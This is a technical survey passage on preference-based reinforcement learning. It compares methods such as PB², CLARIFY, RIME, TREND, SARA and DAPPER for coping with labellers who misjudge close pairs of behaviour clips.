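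S-EPOA uses unlabelled pairs and cuts shorter pairs out of labelled ones, as SURF does. Without these techniques, S-EPOA and the baselines all did worse. SURF is therefore the closest baseline, and S-EPOA's margin over it is uncertain. With 500 queries at $\epsilon=0.3$, S-EPOA's return was 444 and SURF's was 404. With 10,000 queries, the returns were 569 and 468. S-EPOA also led at 1,000 and 2,000 queries, but none of the four leads exceeds 1.5 standard errors if each figure is an average of five runs, as in the main tests.

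### One network or several

S-EPOA and PB² both reward behaviour that differs, but at different times and in different networks.

| | S-EPOA | PB² |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and critics | One of each for all skills | One of each for every agent |
| What the behaviours share | All network weights | The reward model, and the anchor's weights after each round |
| Practice before the first query | 500,000 to 1,000,000 steps | 9,000 steps per agent |
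| Reward for variety after that | None | Between rounds of queries |
| Choice of queries | Highest score | Random pairs of recent clips |

PB² uses 1.5 million steps in total on a walking or running task, so S-EPOA's pretraining alone takes between a third and two thirds as much experience. However, the pretraining reward does not depend on the task, so the same Quadruped skills could be reused for walking and running, or for a new labeller with different preferences, whereas PB² would have to train its agents again. Sharing weights between skills may also reduce the training needed, because a network that has learned to keep the robot upright can use that in every skill.

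A single network with many skills can recover quickly from a mistaken reward. Suppose early labels favour sliding and later ones correct this. If the agent already has a skill for running, $R_\theta$ can learn to give it the highest reward, and the agent can switch to it in the next episode. In PB², copying the anchor may already have overwritten the explorer that had learned to run.

PB² is better placed than S-EPOA to find new movements. If S-EPOA's pretraining never produced upright running, nothing later in training rewards the agent for looking for it. S-EPOA may also lose existing skills, because training the highest-rated skill changes the weights that produce all the others, and the other skills may drift towards the same movement. PB²'s agents can't affect each other in this way between rounds, and the anchor replaces any explorer that has gone wrong.

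### Early preference learning with evolution

Research on these problems began before deep PbRL. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) wanted to train swarms of small robots without a simulator or a hand-written reward. A robot demonstrated a behaviour, a person ranked it against earlier ones, and a program learned to estimate the person's ranking. The program grouped similar sensor and motor readings and described each behaviour by the share of time the robot spent in each group.

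Akrour and colleagues used variety to make the first question easier. They note that randomly generated behaviours are usually dull and therefore hard to rank, so their program generated a set and showed the one that spread its time most evenly over different readings, then the one that differed most from it.

After that, variety served exploration. New behaviours came from an evolution strategy, which makes random variations of the current best controller, tries them, keeps the best and repeats. It judged them by the estimated return plus a weighted bonus for differing from the most similar behaviour already shown. If $a$ and $b$ count the kinds of readings that only one of two behaviours produced, and $c$ counts those that both produced, their difference is

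$$\Delta=\frac{a+b-c}{\sqrt{a+c}\,\sqrt{b+c}}$$

For two behaviours with ten kinds of readings each, $\Delta$ is 2 if they share none, 0.5 if they share five and −1 if they share all ten. The bonus was necessary because the estimated return gave no credit for readings that the robot had never produced. The person saw only the winner from each search's population.

*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) replaces the bonus with a calculation of which new behaviour would be most useful to show. The program considers all the reward functions that fit the rankings so far. Under each one, it scores the candidate and the best behaviour to date and takes the higher score, then averages these scores across the reward functions. Suppose two reward functions are equally plausible and both give the best behaviour a score of 0.5. A candidate that scores 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other is worth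 $(0.9+0.5)/2=0.70$. A near-copy that scores 0.52 and 0.48 is worth 0.51. The rule thus avoids near-copies, although its purpose is to find a good behaviour with few questions.

Akrour and colleagues tested their method on a simulated cancer treatment and on a car that has to climb out of a valley. After about 15 rankings, it performed as well as a method that had learned from an expert's demonstration. CMA-ES, a standard evolutionary algorithm, did not reach that level on either task within the number of rankings tested. The simulated expert always preferred the better run, so these tests did not include errors on close pairs. Akrour and colleagues leave robustness to ranking mistakes for later work.

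### A labeller who errs below a margin

That later work came in *Interactive Robot Education* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2013), where the program assumes that people make mistakes only when two behaviours are close in value. If the true difference is $z$, the person is always right once $|z|$ exceeds some margin, and below it the chance of a right answer falls steadily to one half. The program does not know the margin, so it treats every value from 0 to $M$ as equally likely. The chance of preferring the first behaviour is then

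$$P=\frac12+\frac{z}{2M}\left(1+\ln\frac{M}{|z|}\right)$$

for differences up to $M$. With $M=1$, the person errs 47 per cent of the time at a difference of 0.01, 33 per cent at 0.1, 8 per cent at 0.5 and never at 1. This gradual decline is closer to the human results in the CLARIFY experiment than the sudden threshold in PB²'s labeller.

The program uses the formula to update its beliefs about the reward. A single answer never rules out a reward function under which the two behaviours are close, so the program can recover from a mistake. In a test where a real wheeled robot had to reach another robot, the researchers gave the answers themselves by touching its front or back sensors. In one of five runs, the third answer was wrong and misled the robot, but it recovered after one more answer. But that mistake favoured a behaviour that spent much less time at the goal, so it is not a good example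 of an error on a close pair.

The simulated tests do cover such errors. In a grid of 25 squares, Akrour and colleagues varied both the labeller's real $M$ and the $M$ that the program assumed, using 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Learning speed depended mainly on the real value. But a labeller whose real value was 0.25 made more mistakes when the program assumed 1 than when it assumed 0.25. A program that assumes its labeller is less reliable learns more slowly from each answer, so it keeps showing mediocre behaviours that are hard to compare, which leads to more mistakes.

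This result complicates the case for error filters and other cautious ways of treating labels. Discounting answers limits the damage from each mistake, but it can also lead to more mistakes because the clips improve more slowly. The effect may be smaller in tasks where practice makes clips more alike. In the grid, errors were most common at the start, when all the behaviours were poor.

*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) describes this difficulty at the start of learning and a second one at the end, when all the suggestions are good and people easily misrank them. It uses the same error model on harder tasks. Balancing a pole on a cart took two comparisons on average at every error setting. Keeping a simulated bicycle upright took 15 comparisons at a low error setting, and results worsened gradually as errors increased.

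For the bicycle, Akrour and colleagues used CMA-ES to search over the controller's 210 weights, again sampling many variants of a good solution and moving towards the best. They used this population only to find a controller that scored well on the learned reward. The person compared one new behaviour at a time with their memory of the best earlier one. PB², which Akrour co-wrote more than a decade later, takes the opposite approach. It trains varied agents to make labelling errors less likely but does not model when the labeller errs.

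### Asking people what looks different

Quality-diversity algorithms are evolutionary methods that search for many different good solutions. The best-known, MAP-Elites, divides the possible behaviours into cells, such as regions of a map where a robot might end up, and keeps the best solution found for each cell. Someone normally has to decide in advance which features define the cells. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, learn those features from people instead.

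The labeller sees three solutions and picks which of two is more like the first. A network places every solution at a point in a small space, and training reduces the loss

$$L=\max\big(0,\;m+D(z_1,z_2)-D(z_1,z_3)\big)$$

where $D$ is the distance between two points, the labeller has judged solution 2 to be the more similar, and $m$ is a required margin. With a margin of 0.5, distances of 0.5 and 0.8 give a loss of 0.2, so training moves solution 2 closer or solution 3 further away until the distances differ by at least 0.5. The dimensions of this space then define the cells. As the search finds better solutions, the program asks about those too and refits the network, because features learned from random early solutions may not describe later ones.

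For a simulated robot arm, the search using similarity judgements reached 77 per cent of the cells defined by the arm's true end position. A search that used the true position throughout reached 80 per cent, and the best method without similarity judgements reached 63 per cent. However, the final archive from the similarity-based search covered only 60 per cent of the true cells, because the learned features did not match the true ones perfectly and the search discarded some solutions it should have kept. In a 50-person study of generated images, 58 per cent preferred the more varied set and 32 per cent preferred the ordinary one.

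Variety here serves to widen the set of solutions. A known formula supplies the quality score, so nobody has to judge which of two behaviours is better. The feedback instead concerns which of two behaviours is more similar to a third. The arm and maze tests simulated these judgements by measuring exact positions, so in those main results even the closest comparisons were judged correctly. A real person would presumably struggle when both options are about equally similar to the third, which is a different kind of close-pair problem.

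The learned distance could still help with preference queries, because a bonus based on human similarity judgements would reward differences people can see, whereas PB²'s discriminator can reward differences too small to see. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a related method in which people look at three solutions and pick the most similar pair and the most different pair. It reports better results than the method by Ding and colleagues on a set of standard tests. But either approach would need extra labels, and behaviours that look different may still have the same return.

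### Comparing groups of solutions

Evolutionary search also helps when a problem has several conflicting aims, such as a design that should be both cheap and strong. The search produces a population of solutions with different trade-offs, and a person has to find the one they like best. *Direct Preference-Based Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization with Dueling Bandits* (Huang, Wang and Li, 2024) treats finding that solution as a dueling bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly compares options, with partly random outcomes, to learn which one wins most often.

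A population often has more than 100 solutions, too many for a person to compare one by one. The program groups solutions with similar scores on the objectives into $K$ clusters. It chooses two promising clusters, picks a random solution from each for the person to compare, and credits the result to both the clusters and the two solutions. Over $T$ comparisons, the upper bound on regret then grows with $K^2\log T$ instead of $N^2\log T$, where $N$ is the number of solutions. Grouping 100 solutions into ten clusters reduces the squared factor from 10,000 to 100.

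Clustering is meant to reduce the number of questions, but it should also make many of them clearer, since solutions from different clusters usually differ more than solutions from the same one. Closely matched clusters raise the theoretical limit, which includes a term proportional to $1/(p-0.5)^2$, where $p$ is the chance that one cluster beats another. This expression is 100 at $p=0.6$ and 10,000 at $p=0.51$. Exact ties would make it infinite, so the proof assumes that there are none. PB²'s labeller would violate this assumption for any two clusters whose members all have nearly equal returns.

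The population also becomes less varied as the search approaches what the person wants, so later questions compare more similar solutions, as in PbRL. Huang and colleagues therefore stop asking questions once another round barely changes their estimate of the person's preferences. A similar test could keep a PbRL program from using its last queries on clips that nobody can tell apart, although a stable estimate may also mean that the agent is stuck.

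### Evolving language-model adapters

Language models that learn from preferences can also settle into a narrow range of behaviour, giving many answers that follow the same template. To address this, *EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) evolves 32 adapters, small sets of weights added to a fixed 7-billion-parameter language model to change how it answers. Over 50 generations, the method mutates the adapters, mixes some of them with others from an archive, and scores each one for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. It favours adapters that no other beats on all three scores and, among equals, those least like the rest.

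The measure of variety is coverage, the share of 50 prompt groups on which a method does clearly better than chance. EvoPref's median coverage over 30 runs was 82.5 per cent, compared with 70.0 per cent for ORPO, the best ordinary training method on this measure. Their accuracy on a general preference benchmark was almost the same, at 75.5 and 75.0 per cent. Removing EvoPref's selection for unusual adapters lowered its coverage to 70.0 per cent, which is good evidence that selecting for variety matters within this method.

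The comparison with ordinary training is harder to interpret because EvoPref produces more than 100 adapters, while ORPO produces one model. DPO, a widely used training method, reached 67.1 per cent coverage. Random search reached 68.8 per cent with less accurate adapters, so high coverage alone does not show that training succeeded.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes EvoPref differently from Guo and colleagues, with a different base model, 200 generations instead of 50, and a grid of 75 cells instead of 1,000. The two papers may describe separate experiments under one name, but the exact figures deserve caution until someone explains the difference.

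EvoPref uses variety only to widen the set of solutions. Automatic scorers, rather than people, compare the adapters during the search, so the experiments do not test labelling errors on close pairs. Guo and colleagues suggest adding human feedback to the search in future. Close pairs would then be a practical problem, because many adapters are slight mutations or mixtures of others and would probably answer the same prompt similarly.

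## Remedies that keep a single agent

PB² trains extra agents to get clips that are easier to compare. Other remedies avoid this extra training by keeping one agent and changing the question labellers are asked, how pairs are chosen, or how the reward model learns from the labels. Most tests of the methods that tolerate wrong labels have used simulated labellers that err at random, unlike people comparing similar clips.

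### Letting the labeller decline

The simplest change is to let a labeller who sees no difference call a tie or skip the pair. Simulated labellers with these options did little harm in the B-Pref benchmark. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a paper on filtering out wrong labels, reports a similar test with five runs per method. PEBBLE's average return on the Quadruped was 620 with perfect labels and 743 with a labeller who called near-equal pairs ties. For MRN, another method built on PEBBLE, the figures were 683 and 667. The standard deviations range from about 100 to 300, so neither difference means much, but there is no sign that ties lower returns.

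Those programs have access to the true returns, so they always detect a close pair, whereas people have to notice that they can't tell. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five people and a simulated four-legged robot. Each person judged 105 pairs of clips, with a clip of the desired posture playing above them, and could answer "left", "right" or "can't decide". The clips differed in the height and tilt of the robot's body. On the most similar pairs, people answered "can't decide" about 60 per cent of the time. When they did choose, they were right more than 80 per cent of the time at every level of similarity.

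Suppose 100 pairs are as similar as that. If people had to choose, they would guess on 60 pairs and get about 30 of them wrong, along with up to 8 of the other 40. If they could decline, the dataset would have 40 labels with at most 8 errors. The error rate would fall from as much as 38 per cent to 20 per cent or less, but not to zero.

The labellers in the CLARIFY experiment could also skip pairs, but they did worse, and a third of their answers on OPRL's pairs were wrong. The people in the DAPPER test had an easier job because they compared only two visible features and could see the target. A reference clip might help in other tasks, but often none exists, because researchers often ask about preferences when nobody can yet produce the behaviour.

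A tie records two clips as equally good, so it suits different gaits that the labeller likes equally. When one clip may be better but the labeller can't see which, skipping the pair is safer because it records no judgement. Skipping also takes time. If people answer only 53 per cent of pairs, as they did with OPRL, they have to watch about 188 pairs to give 100 answers. At three to five seconds a pair, the extra 88 take four to seven minutes.

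Neither answer helps an agent that improves in steps too small to see.

### Asking which comparison is easier

A labeller can also help choose which pair of clips to compare. In *Comparing Comparisons*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose the distinguishability query, which shows two pairs of clips at once. The labeller first indicates which pair is easier to tell apart and then gives a preference for that pair only.

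The extra answer indicates how strong a preference is. If one pair has returns of 40 and 20 and the other has returns of 40 and 38.5, the labeller should find the first pair easier to judge. The program then learns both that 40 beats 20 and that this gap is larger than the other one, whereas an ordinary preference gives only the order. Feng and colleagues report faster learning from less data, particularly in classical control tasks, where the strength of preferences matters most.

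It is less clear whether this beats a skip button. If the labeller would have to guess on 65 per cent of pairs, as in the earlier estimate for a single agent late in training, both pairs in a distinguishability query would be too close to call 42 per cent of the time. Each query would then yield, on average, 0.58 reliable answers and 0.42 guesses. A labeller who watches the same four clips as two ordinary pairs, and skips whenever necessary, would give 0.70 reliable answers and no guesses. The distinguishability query is therefore better only if the information it provides about strength of preference outweighs this difference. Allowing people to reject both pairs would remove most of the guesses.

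*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces comparisons with labels on single clips, which users mark as good or bad. The method pools the labels of users with similar tastes so that one person's mistakes matter less. Users never have to choose between two similar clips, but two good clips of different quality get the same label, and each user has to settle on a standard for "good".

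### Choosing clearer pairs with CLARIFY

Skipped pairs also show which kinds of pairs people can't judge, and CLARIFY learns from them to avoid asking about similar pairs. Its transformer encoder turns each segment into an embedding, a list of 16 numbers that can be treated as a point in space. Training moves the points until the distance between two points indicates how easily a labeller can tell their segments apart.

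Two losses do most of this. Write $d$ for the distance between two embeddings. The ambiguity loss is

$$L_{\text{amb}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\text{answered}}\big[d(z_0,z_1)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{skipped}}\big[d(z_0,z_1)\big]$$

It pushes the two segments of an answered pair apart and pulls those of a skipped pair together. Used alone, it can overfit a small set of labels or collapse many segments onto the same point. It also does not take into account which segment the labeller preferred.

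The quadrilateral loss uses that information. It takes two answered queries, with winners $z_+$ and $z'_+$ and losers $z_-$ and $z'_-$:

$$L_{\text{quad}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[d(z_+,z'_-)+d(z'_+,z_-)-d(z_+,z'_+)-d(z_-,z'_-)\big]$$

For each pair of queries, the loss pulls the two winners together and the two losers together, and pushes each winner away from the other query's loser. With 100 answers, there are 4,950 pairs to learn from. Some of these pairs are misleading. If one query compares returns of 20 and 5 and another compares 45 and 30, the loss pulls 20 towards 45 and away from 30, although 20 is closer to 30. Such errors seem to average out. In a toy test with 1,000 points worth between 0 and 1, the loss arranged them in a smooth progression from low to high.

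Mu and colleagues tested the two losses separately and together on a Meta-World task, sweeping an object into a hole. The success rate was 40 per cent with neither loss, 53 per cent with the ambiguity loss alone, 62 per cent with the quadrilateral loss alone and 68 per cent with both.

The program then chooses pairs by rejection sampling, drawing many candidates and keeping some more often than others. It sorts the labelled pairs into bins by distance and estimates the share $c$ of clear pairs in each bin. A bin's weight is the average of two scores, $\max(0,\,2c-1)$ and $c/(1-c)$, each scaled to sum to 1 across bins.

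Suppose 50 per cent of the candidate pairs are near, 40 per cent are at medium distance and 10 per cent are far apart, and that 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the pairs in these bins are clear. The weights are then 0.02, 0.17 and 0.81. Multiplying each weight by the number of candidates in its bin and rescaling gives a selection that is 6 per cent near, 43 per cent medium and 51 per cent far. The share of clear pairs rises from 48 to 74 per cent, and almost half of the selected pairs still come from the near and medium bins. From the selected pairs, the program then picks those on which its reward ensemble disagrees most.

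### How well CLARIFY works

With a simulated labeller who skips close pairs at $\epsilon=0.5$, CLARIFY chose far more pairs that the labeller could answer than OPRL did, which chooses pairs by disagreement alone. The table gives the share of answerable pairs for each method, including MR, a plain reward network used as a baseline.

| Task | CLARIFY | MR | OPRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a dial | 76% | 47% | 32% |
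| Hammering a nail | 63% | 50% | 13% |
| Sweeping into a hole | 69% | 37% | 26% |
| Walker, walking | 47% | 36% | 16% |

OPRL is last in every row, which we would expect from the S-EPOA result about disagreement if MR chose its pairs without regard to disagreement.

Clearer questions generally led to better agents. On the dial task, CLARIFY succeeded 78 per cent of the time and OPRL 57 per cent, while an agent trained on the true reward succeeded 77 per cent of the time. On the harder task of closing a box, the success rates were 29 per cent for CLARIFY, 8 per cent for OPRL and 95 per cent for the agent trained on the true reward. LiRE nearly matched CLARIFY on the Walker, scoring 789 to CLARIFY's 796, even though Mu and colleagues discarded the close pairs that LiRE normally keeps as ties.

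CLARIFY also needed fewer labels. On the dial task, it did as well with 100 queries as a baseline did with 2,000. Mu and colleagues call that baseline MR, but this may be a mistake, because its averages at 1,000 queries are identical to OPRL's in the main comparison and far above MR's.

CLARIFY also did better than OPRL in the Walker test where Mu and colleagues gave the labels themselves. With CLARIFY, 87 per cent of the labels were correct, against 67 per cent with OPRL, and the average return was 421, against 266. The difference in return is about four standard errors, which is strong for a test with three runs per method. But both returns, from 100 labels per run, are far below the 796 that CLARIFY reached with 200 queries to a simulated labeller. That labeller never gives a wrong answer, so simulated scores probably overstate how well agents would do with labels from people.

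Choosing only the clearest pairs worked less well in tests by Mu and colleagues. When they always chose pairs at the distances where clear answers were most common, success fell from 78 to 61 per cent on the dial task and from 68 to 49 per cent on the sweeping task, where OPRL reached 61 per cent. They attribute the fall to too little variety among the chosen pairs. Labels on such similar pairs repeat the same information, that good clips are better than terrible ones.

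These experiments were all offline. For three of the tasks, Mu and colleagues used better recordings than earlier work because every method might otherwise have failed when the labeller skipped many pairs. The buffer of an agent that is still learning may contain few clear pairs, in which case CLARIFY could only avoid the worst questions.

### Filtering labels with RIME

Some labels are wrong even when the pairs are well chosen. RIME, which builds on PEBBLE, is a method for detecting them. A flexible network usually learns the broad pattern in its data before it memorises the exceptions, so a label to which the network still assigns a very low probability may be a mistake.

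For an ordinary preference, RIME's measure of surprise equals the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the labeller's choice. The program keeps a label if the loss is below a lower bound:

$$\tau_{\text{lower}}=-\ln\rho+\alpha\rho+\beta_t\,s$$

Here $\rho$ is the largest loss among the labels that the program used in its last update, $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The weight $\beta_t$ falls from 3 to 1 during training, so the filter starts out lenient. If a label's loss exceeds an upper bound of $3\ln 10$, about 6.9, the program reverses the label and uses it. It ignores labels whose losses fall between the two bounds.

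With $\rho=0.7$ and $s=0.5$, the lower bound falls from 2.2 at the start to 1.2 at the end. The method therefore keeps a label if the model gave the labeller's choice a probability of at least 11 per cent at the start, or 30 per cent at the end. It reverses a label only if that probability is below 0.1 per cent.

A filter that relies on the reward model's predictions needs a reasonable model to start with. RIME therefore trains the reward model to predict the novelty reward during the practice phase, instead of starting from random weights when the labels arrive. This warm start also lets the agent keep its critic from the practice phase.

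Cheng and colleagues tested RIME with five rates of randomly flipped labels, up to 30 per cent, and ten runs at each rate. Averaged over the five rates, RIME's return was 838 on the Walker, against 692 for PEBBLE, and 416 on the Quadruped, against 209 for PEBBLE. RIME showed no gain on the Cheetah, where its return was 602 against PEBBLE's 605. On a button-pressing task, RIME's success rate was 86 per cent and PEBBLE's was 50 per cent.

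The filter matters most when errors are common. On Walker with 30 per cent of labels flipped, PEBBLE scored 431, the warm start alone raised this to 483, and the full method reached 741. At 10 per cent, the filter without the warm start did slightly worse than PEBBLE. Label smoothing didn't help at 30 per cent.

RIME also needs more labels as errors increase. With 500 labels on the Walker task, its return fell from 909 at a 10 per cent error rate to 493 at 30 per cent. Doubling the labels to 1,000 raised the return to 741. The hammer task used 80,000 labels at the highest error rate, more than any person would give.

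In one test with real labelling mistakes, five students with no background in robotics taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, with 100 labels per run. The program mixed RIME's and PEBBLE's clips so that the students did not know which method they were labelling for. Nearly 40 per cent of their labels contradicted a reward function written by experts. RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

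That result is encouraging, but Cheng and colleagues did not sort the errors by how similar the two behaviours in each pair were, so it doesn't show what kind of errors RIME overcame. An error rate of 40 per cent could come from people who guessed on 80 per cent of pairs, or from people who judged backflips by a different standard from the experts'.

### Three networks that select labels for each other

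A network that filters its own training data can reinforce its own mistakes. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains three reward networks, arranged in a ring, that select labels for each other. From each batch, each network picks the 60 per cent of labels with the smallest losses, and the next network in the ring trains on them. The networks start from different weights and see the data in different orders, so their mistakes should differ.

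TREND also uses one to three demonstrations of the task. The agent imitates them before the first question, in place of the novelty-seeking practice phase, and keeps training on them alongside its own experience. The demonstrations give it some guidance that wrong labels can't affect.

With 40 per cent of labels flipped, TREND succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on three Meta-World tasks. PEBBLE and RIME did worse, even with the same demonstrations. On the button task, PEBBLE failed completely, exchanging labels between networks raised the success rate to about 40 per cent, and adding one demonstration raised it to about 90 per cent. On the hammer task, the share of correct labels in the training data rose from 60 to about 80 per cent. When each network selected labels for itself, the agent did better than with PEBBLE but worse than when the networks exchanged labels.

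Huang and colleagues also replaced the labeller with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model from 2024. The model could decline to label pairs that looked too similar, but 36 per cent of its labels on a drawer-opening task were wrong. With these labels, TREND reached about 90 per cent success, compared with about 40 per cent for a method that used a demonstration but did not filter the labels. Both methods struggled on the other two tasks, where the model's error rate was as high as 50 per cent, a level at which labels contain no usable signal on average.

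### Why filters miss errors on close pairs

RIME and TREND both use a high loss to detect wrong labels. A wrong label on a clear pair has a high loss because a model that has learned the broad pattern confidently predicts the opposite. On a close pair, a good model predicts a probability near one half, so the loss is near $\ln 2$, about 0.69, whether the label is right or wrong.

Predicted returns of 3 and 2.9 give the two labels losses of 0.64 and 0.74, so a threshold above 0.74 keeps both labels and a threshold below 0.64 removes both. RIME keeps both in the example with bounds of 2.2 and 1.2. It will never reverse either label, because both losses are far below its reversal threshold of 6.9.

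RIME's theory has the same gap. It assumes that every correct label has a loss of at most $\rho$ and proves that a wrong label then has a loss of at least $-\ln(1-e^{-\rho})$. At $\rho=0.3$ that minimum is 1.35, so any threshold between 0.3 and 1.35 separates the two. At $\rho=0.69$ the minimum is also about 0.69, which leaves almost no range for a threshold. A correct label on an evenly matched pair has that loss, so the theorem can separate correct labels from wrong ones only if the data contain no such pairs.

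The filter can also fail when the model is overconfident. If the model predicts a gap of 4 on a pair that is really close, the loss is 0.02 for an answer that agrees with the prediction and 4.02 for one that disagrees. The filter removes the disagreeing answer whether or not it is correct, so that answer cannot correct the model's guess.

TREND may still help a little, because it keeps a fixed share of labels. Suppose 35 of 100 pairs are clear and correctly labelled, and the labeller guesses on the other 65. The clear labels are easiest for a trained network to predict, so if it selects 60 labels, it keeps those 35 and 25 of the guesses. The error rate falls from about 33 to 21 per cent. The improvement would come from discarding close pairs as a group, much as a skip button does, but after the labeller has spent time on them.

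Cheng and colleagues chose random flips because these had proved the most harmful of the simulated errors, and they expected a solution to carry over to easier cases. An error on a close pair usually does less damage than a random flip but is harder to find, so it is not simply an easier case.

A tie avoids the problem. RIME measures how far a label is from the prediction. This distance is zero when a pair predicted at one half is labelled a tie, so the filter keeps the label. Cheng and colleagues tested RIME with simulated ties, and its returns were 955 on the Walker and 784 on the Quadruped, slightly above PEBBLE's. Combining ties with RIME's filter takes few extra resources and uses each for the errors it can handle.

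### Learning from a set of preferred clips

SARA, the method in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, splits every pair and puts the winners in one set and the losers in another, without trying to find the wrong labels. Clips from tied pairs go into both sets. Training then has two stages. One encoder turns each clip into a vector, and a second encoder combines the vectors of many clips into one summary.

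In each round of training, the program divides each set at random into two halves and summarises all four. The loss pulls the two summaries of preferred clips together, does the same for the rejected clips, and pushes preferred and rejected summaries apart. Afterwards the program summarises the whole preferred set as a single vector, $z_p^*$. The reward at time $t$ is the cosine similarity

$$r_t=\cos(z_t,\,z_p^*)$$

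where $z_t$ is the vector for the agent's behaviour up to that time. The value is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

SARA is better suited to errors on close pairs than filtering is. If a labeller misranks two nearly identical clips with returns of 40 and 38.5, the clips swap sets, and neither set's summary changes much. A Bradley–Terry model would have to fit a spurious difference between the clips to score the worse one higher. However, SARA still needs some clear pairs, because when most pairs are close, the two sets contain much the same behaviour and the encoder has little to separate them by.

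The tests used human labels on fixed recordings, with 100 to 500 pairs per task and 0, 10, 20 or 40 per cent of the labels flipped at random. On a one-legged hopping task, SARA scored 85, 84, 83 and 66 at the four rates, and Preference Transformer, a Bradley–Terry baseline, scored 74, 86, 50 and 59. Preference Transformer's rise from 74 to 86 when 10 per cent of the labels were flipped shows how much luck affects these averages, even with eight runs.

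Over six tasks and four error rates, SARA beat Preference Transformer in 16 of 24 comparisons, by 5.5 points on average. The paper reports $p=0.0065$, but the test treats the 24 comparisons as independent. Each task appears four times, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies.

The choice of tasks is a bigger concern, because the recordings for at least one of them are good enough for an agent to score well with a nearly useless reward. On a Walker dataset with 40 per cent of labels flipped, Preference Transformer's learned reward had a correlation of −0.14 with the true reward, yet the agent scored 94, compared with 108 for an agent trained on the true reward. SARA's correlation of 0.51 in the same test is therefore better evidence than its agent's score that it learned the right thing. SARA has only been tried offline, and the paper leaves labels that arrive during training to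 future work.

### Voting on reward functions

In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start from all the reward functions the network could represent and use labels to rule some out. If every label were correct, any function that contradicted a label could be discarded. Under that rule, a single wrong label would permanently remove the true reward function.

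Their method therefore handles answers in batches, usually of ten, and lets the answers vote. A reward function gets one vote for each answer it agrees with. It stays if it has at least

$$\lfloor(1-\gamma)N\rfloor$$

votes, where $N$ is the batch size and $\gamma$ is the largest share of wrong answers that the user expects. With three answers and $\gamma=1/3$, two votes are enough. If one of the three answers is wrong, the true reward function still gets two votes and survives. Nobody has to work out which answer was wrong.

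The program can't list every possible network, so it keeps 16 that satisfy the votes and averages their rewards. It queries only pairs on which at least five of the 16 disagree with the rest. It plans by trying out action sequences in a simulator instead of training a policy.

Xie and colleagues compared batch cutting with PEBBLE's reward learning on the Walker task, using the same planner for both. With perfect labels, batch cutting achieved a return of 459 and PEBBLE's method 444. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, the returns were 417 and 277. The planner achieved 473 with the true reward, so these figures aren't comparable with Walker returns reported elsewhere. Each figure is an average of five runs.

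Voting has an advantage on close pairs, because a vote depends only on the order of two returns and not on the size of the loss. An error on a close pair takes one vote from the true reward, like any other error. But a labeller who guesses on 65 per cent of pairs gets about a third of all pairs wrong, and $\gamma$ must be at least that high. The cuts then remove little, so learning takes more questions. Asking where the networks disagree may also select close pairs.

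The guarantee assumes that the share of wrong labels in every batch is at most $\gamma$. In the main tests, the researchers set $\gamma$ to the true error rate and flipped that share of labels in each batch, so the limit always held. Real errors are less evenly spread. If each answer has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, a batch of ten contains more than two errors about a third of the time, and the chance that ten batches in a row stay within the limit is 2 per cent. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.3 increases this chance to 28 per cent. The method actually uses a smoothed version of the votes, which may be more forgiving. On the Walker with 20 per cent errors, setting $\gamma$ to 0.3 did little harm, but setting it to zero did a lot.

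### Combining these remedies with a population

DAPPER comes closest to testing clearer queries and several policies together. After every ten queries, it trains a new policy from scratch and keeps the old ones. A separate network learns from "can't decide" answers to predict whether a person could judge between two policies. This prediction makes up 60 per cent of each new policy's reward, and the learned preference the rest. PB²'s discriminator measures only whether a network can tell two agents apart, so DAPPER's predictor is closer to what a labeller needs.

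In simulation, with a labeller that could judge only widely separated pairs, DAPPER reached the target posture with the fewest queries. Without the reward for being easy to judge, it needed more than three times as many. Two single-policy methods failed to reach the target within 2,000 queries. The simulated labeller measured distance from a known target in two features, which is much simpler than judging a run.

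DAPPER also uses its predictions to choose which old policy to compare with the new one. Kadokawa and colleagues found, as Mu and colleagues did, that favouring easy judgements too strongly reduces variety. At their recommended setting, the formula as printed makes the easiest policy to judge only 0.1 per cent more likely to be chosen than the hardest. DAPPER's benefit therefore probably comes from how the policies are trained and hardly at all from the selection. Kadokawa and colleagues suggest adding a method that tolerates wrong labels, but have not tested one.

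A filter such as RIME may treat a population's most useful labels as mistakes. A population is most useful when an explorer finds good behaviour that the reward model scores too low. In PB²'s maze, the labels that corrected the model were those that contradicted it. If the model gives a sliding Cheetah a return 7 higher than one that runs upright, and the labeller prefers the runner, the loss is just over 7. This exceeds RIME's upper bound, so RIME reverses the label. RIME starts leniently to avoid discarding labels on unfamiliar behaviour, but the upper bound stays fixed throughout.

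Ties don't carry this risk, so a tie or skip button is the sensible first addition to any of these methods. The table lists the choices, and in it "untested" means none of the studies discussed here tried the remedy with a population of agents.

| Remedy | When it suits | Cost in labels | Cost in computing and data | With a population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie or skip option | Labellers notice when they can't judge | More pairs to watch per answer | None | Tested in DAPPER with a simulated labeller; untested in PB² |
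| Distinguishability query | The strength of preferences matters | Four clips and two answers per query | A reward model that can use both answers | Untested |
| CLARIFY | A large store of varied recordings exists | 200 to 1,000 queries in the main tests; some gain with 100 | An encoder that needs retraining after each batch | Untested; DAPPER tests a related idea |
| RIME | Labellers make mistakes on clear pairs | About twice as many when 20% or more are wrong | Three reward networks, as in PEBBLE | Untested; may reverse labels that correct the model |
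| TREND | Many labels are wrong and someone can demonstrate the task | Each network ignores 40% of every batch | One to three demonstrations | Untested |
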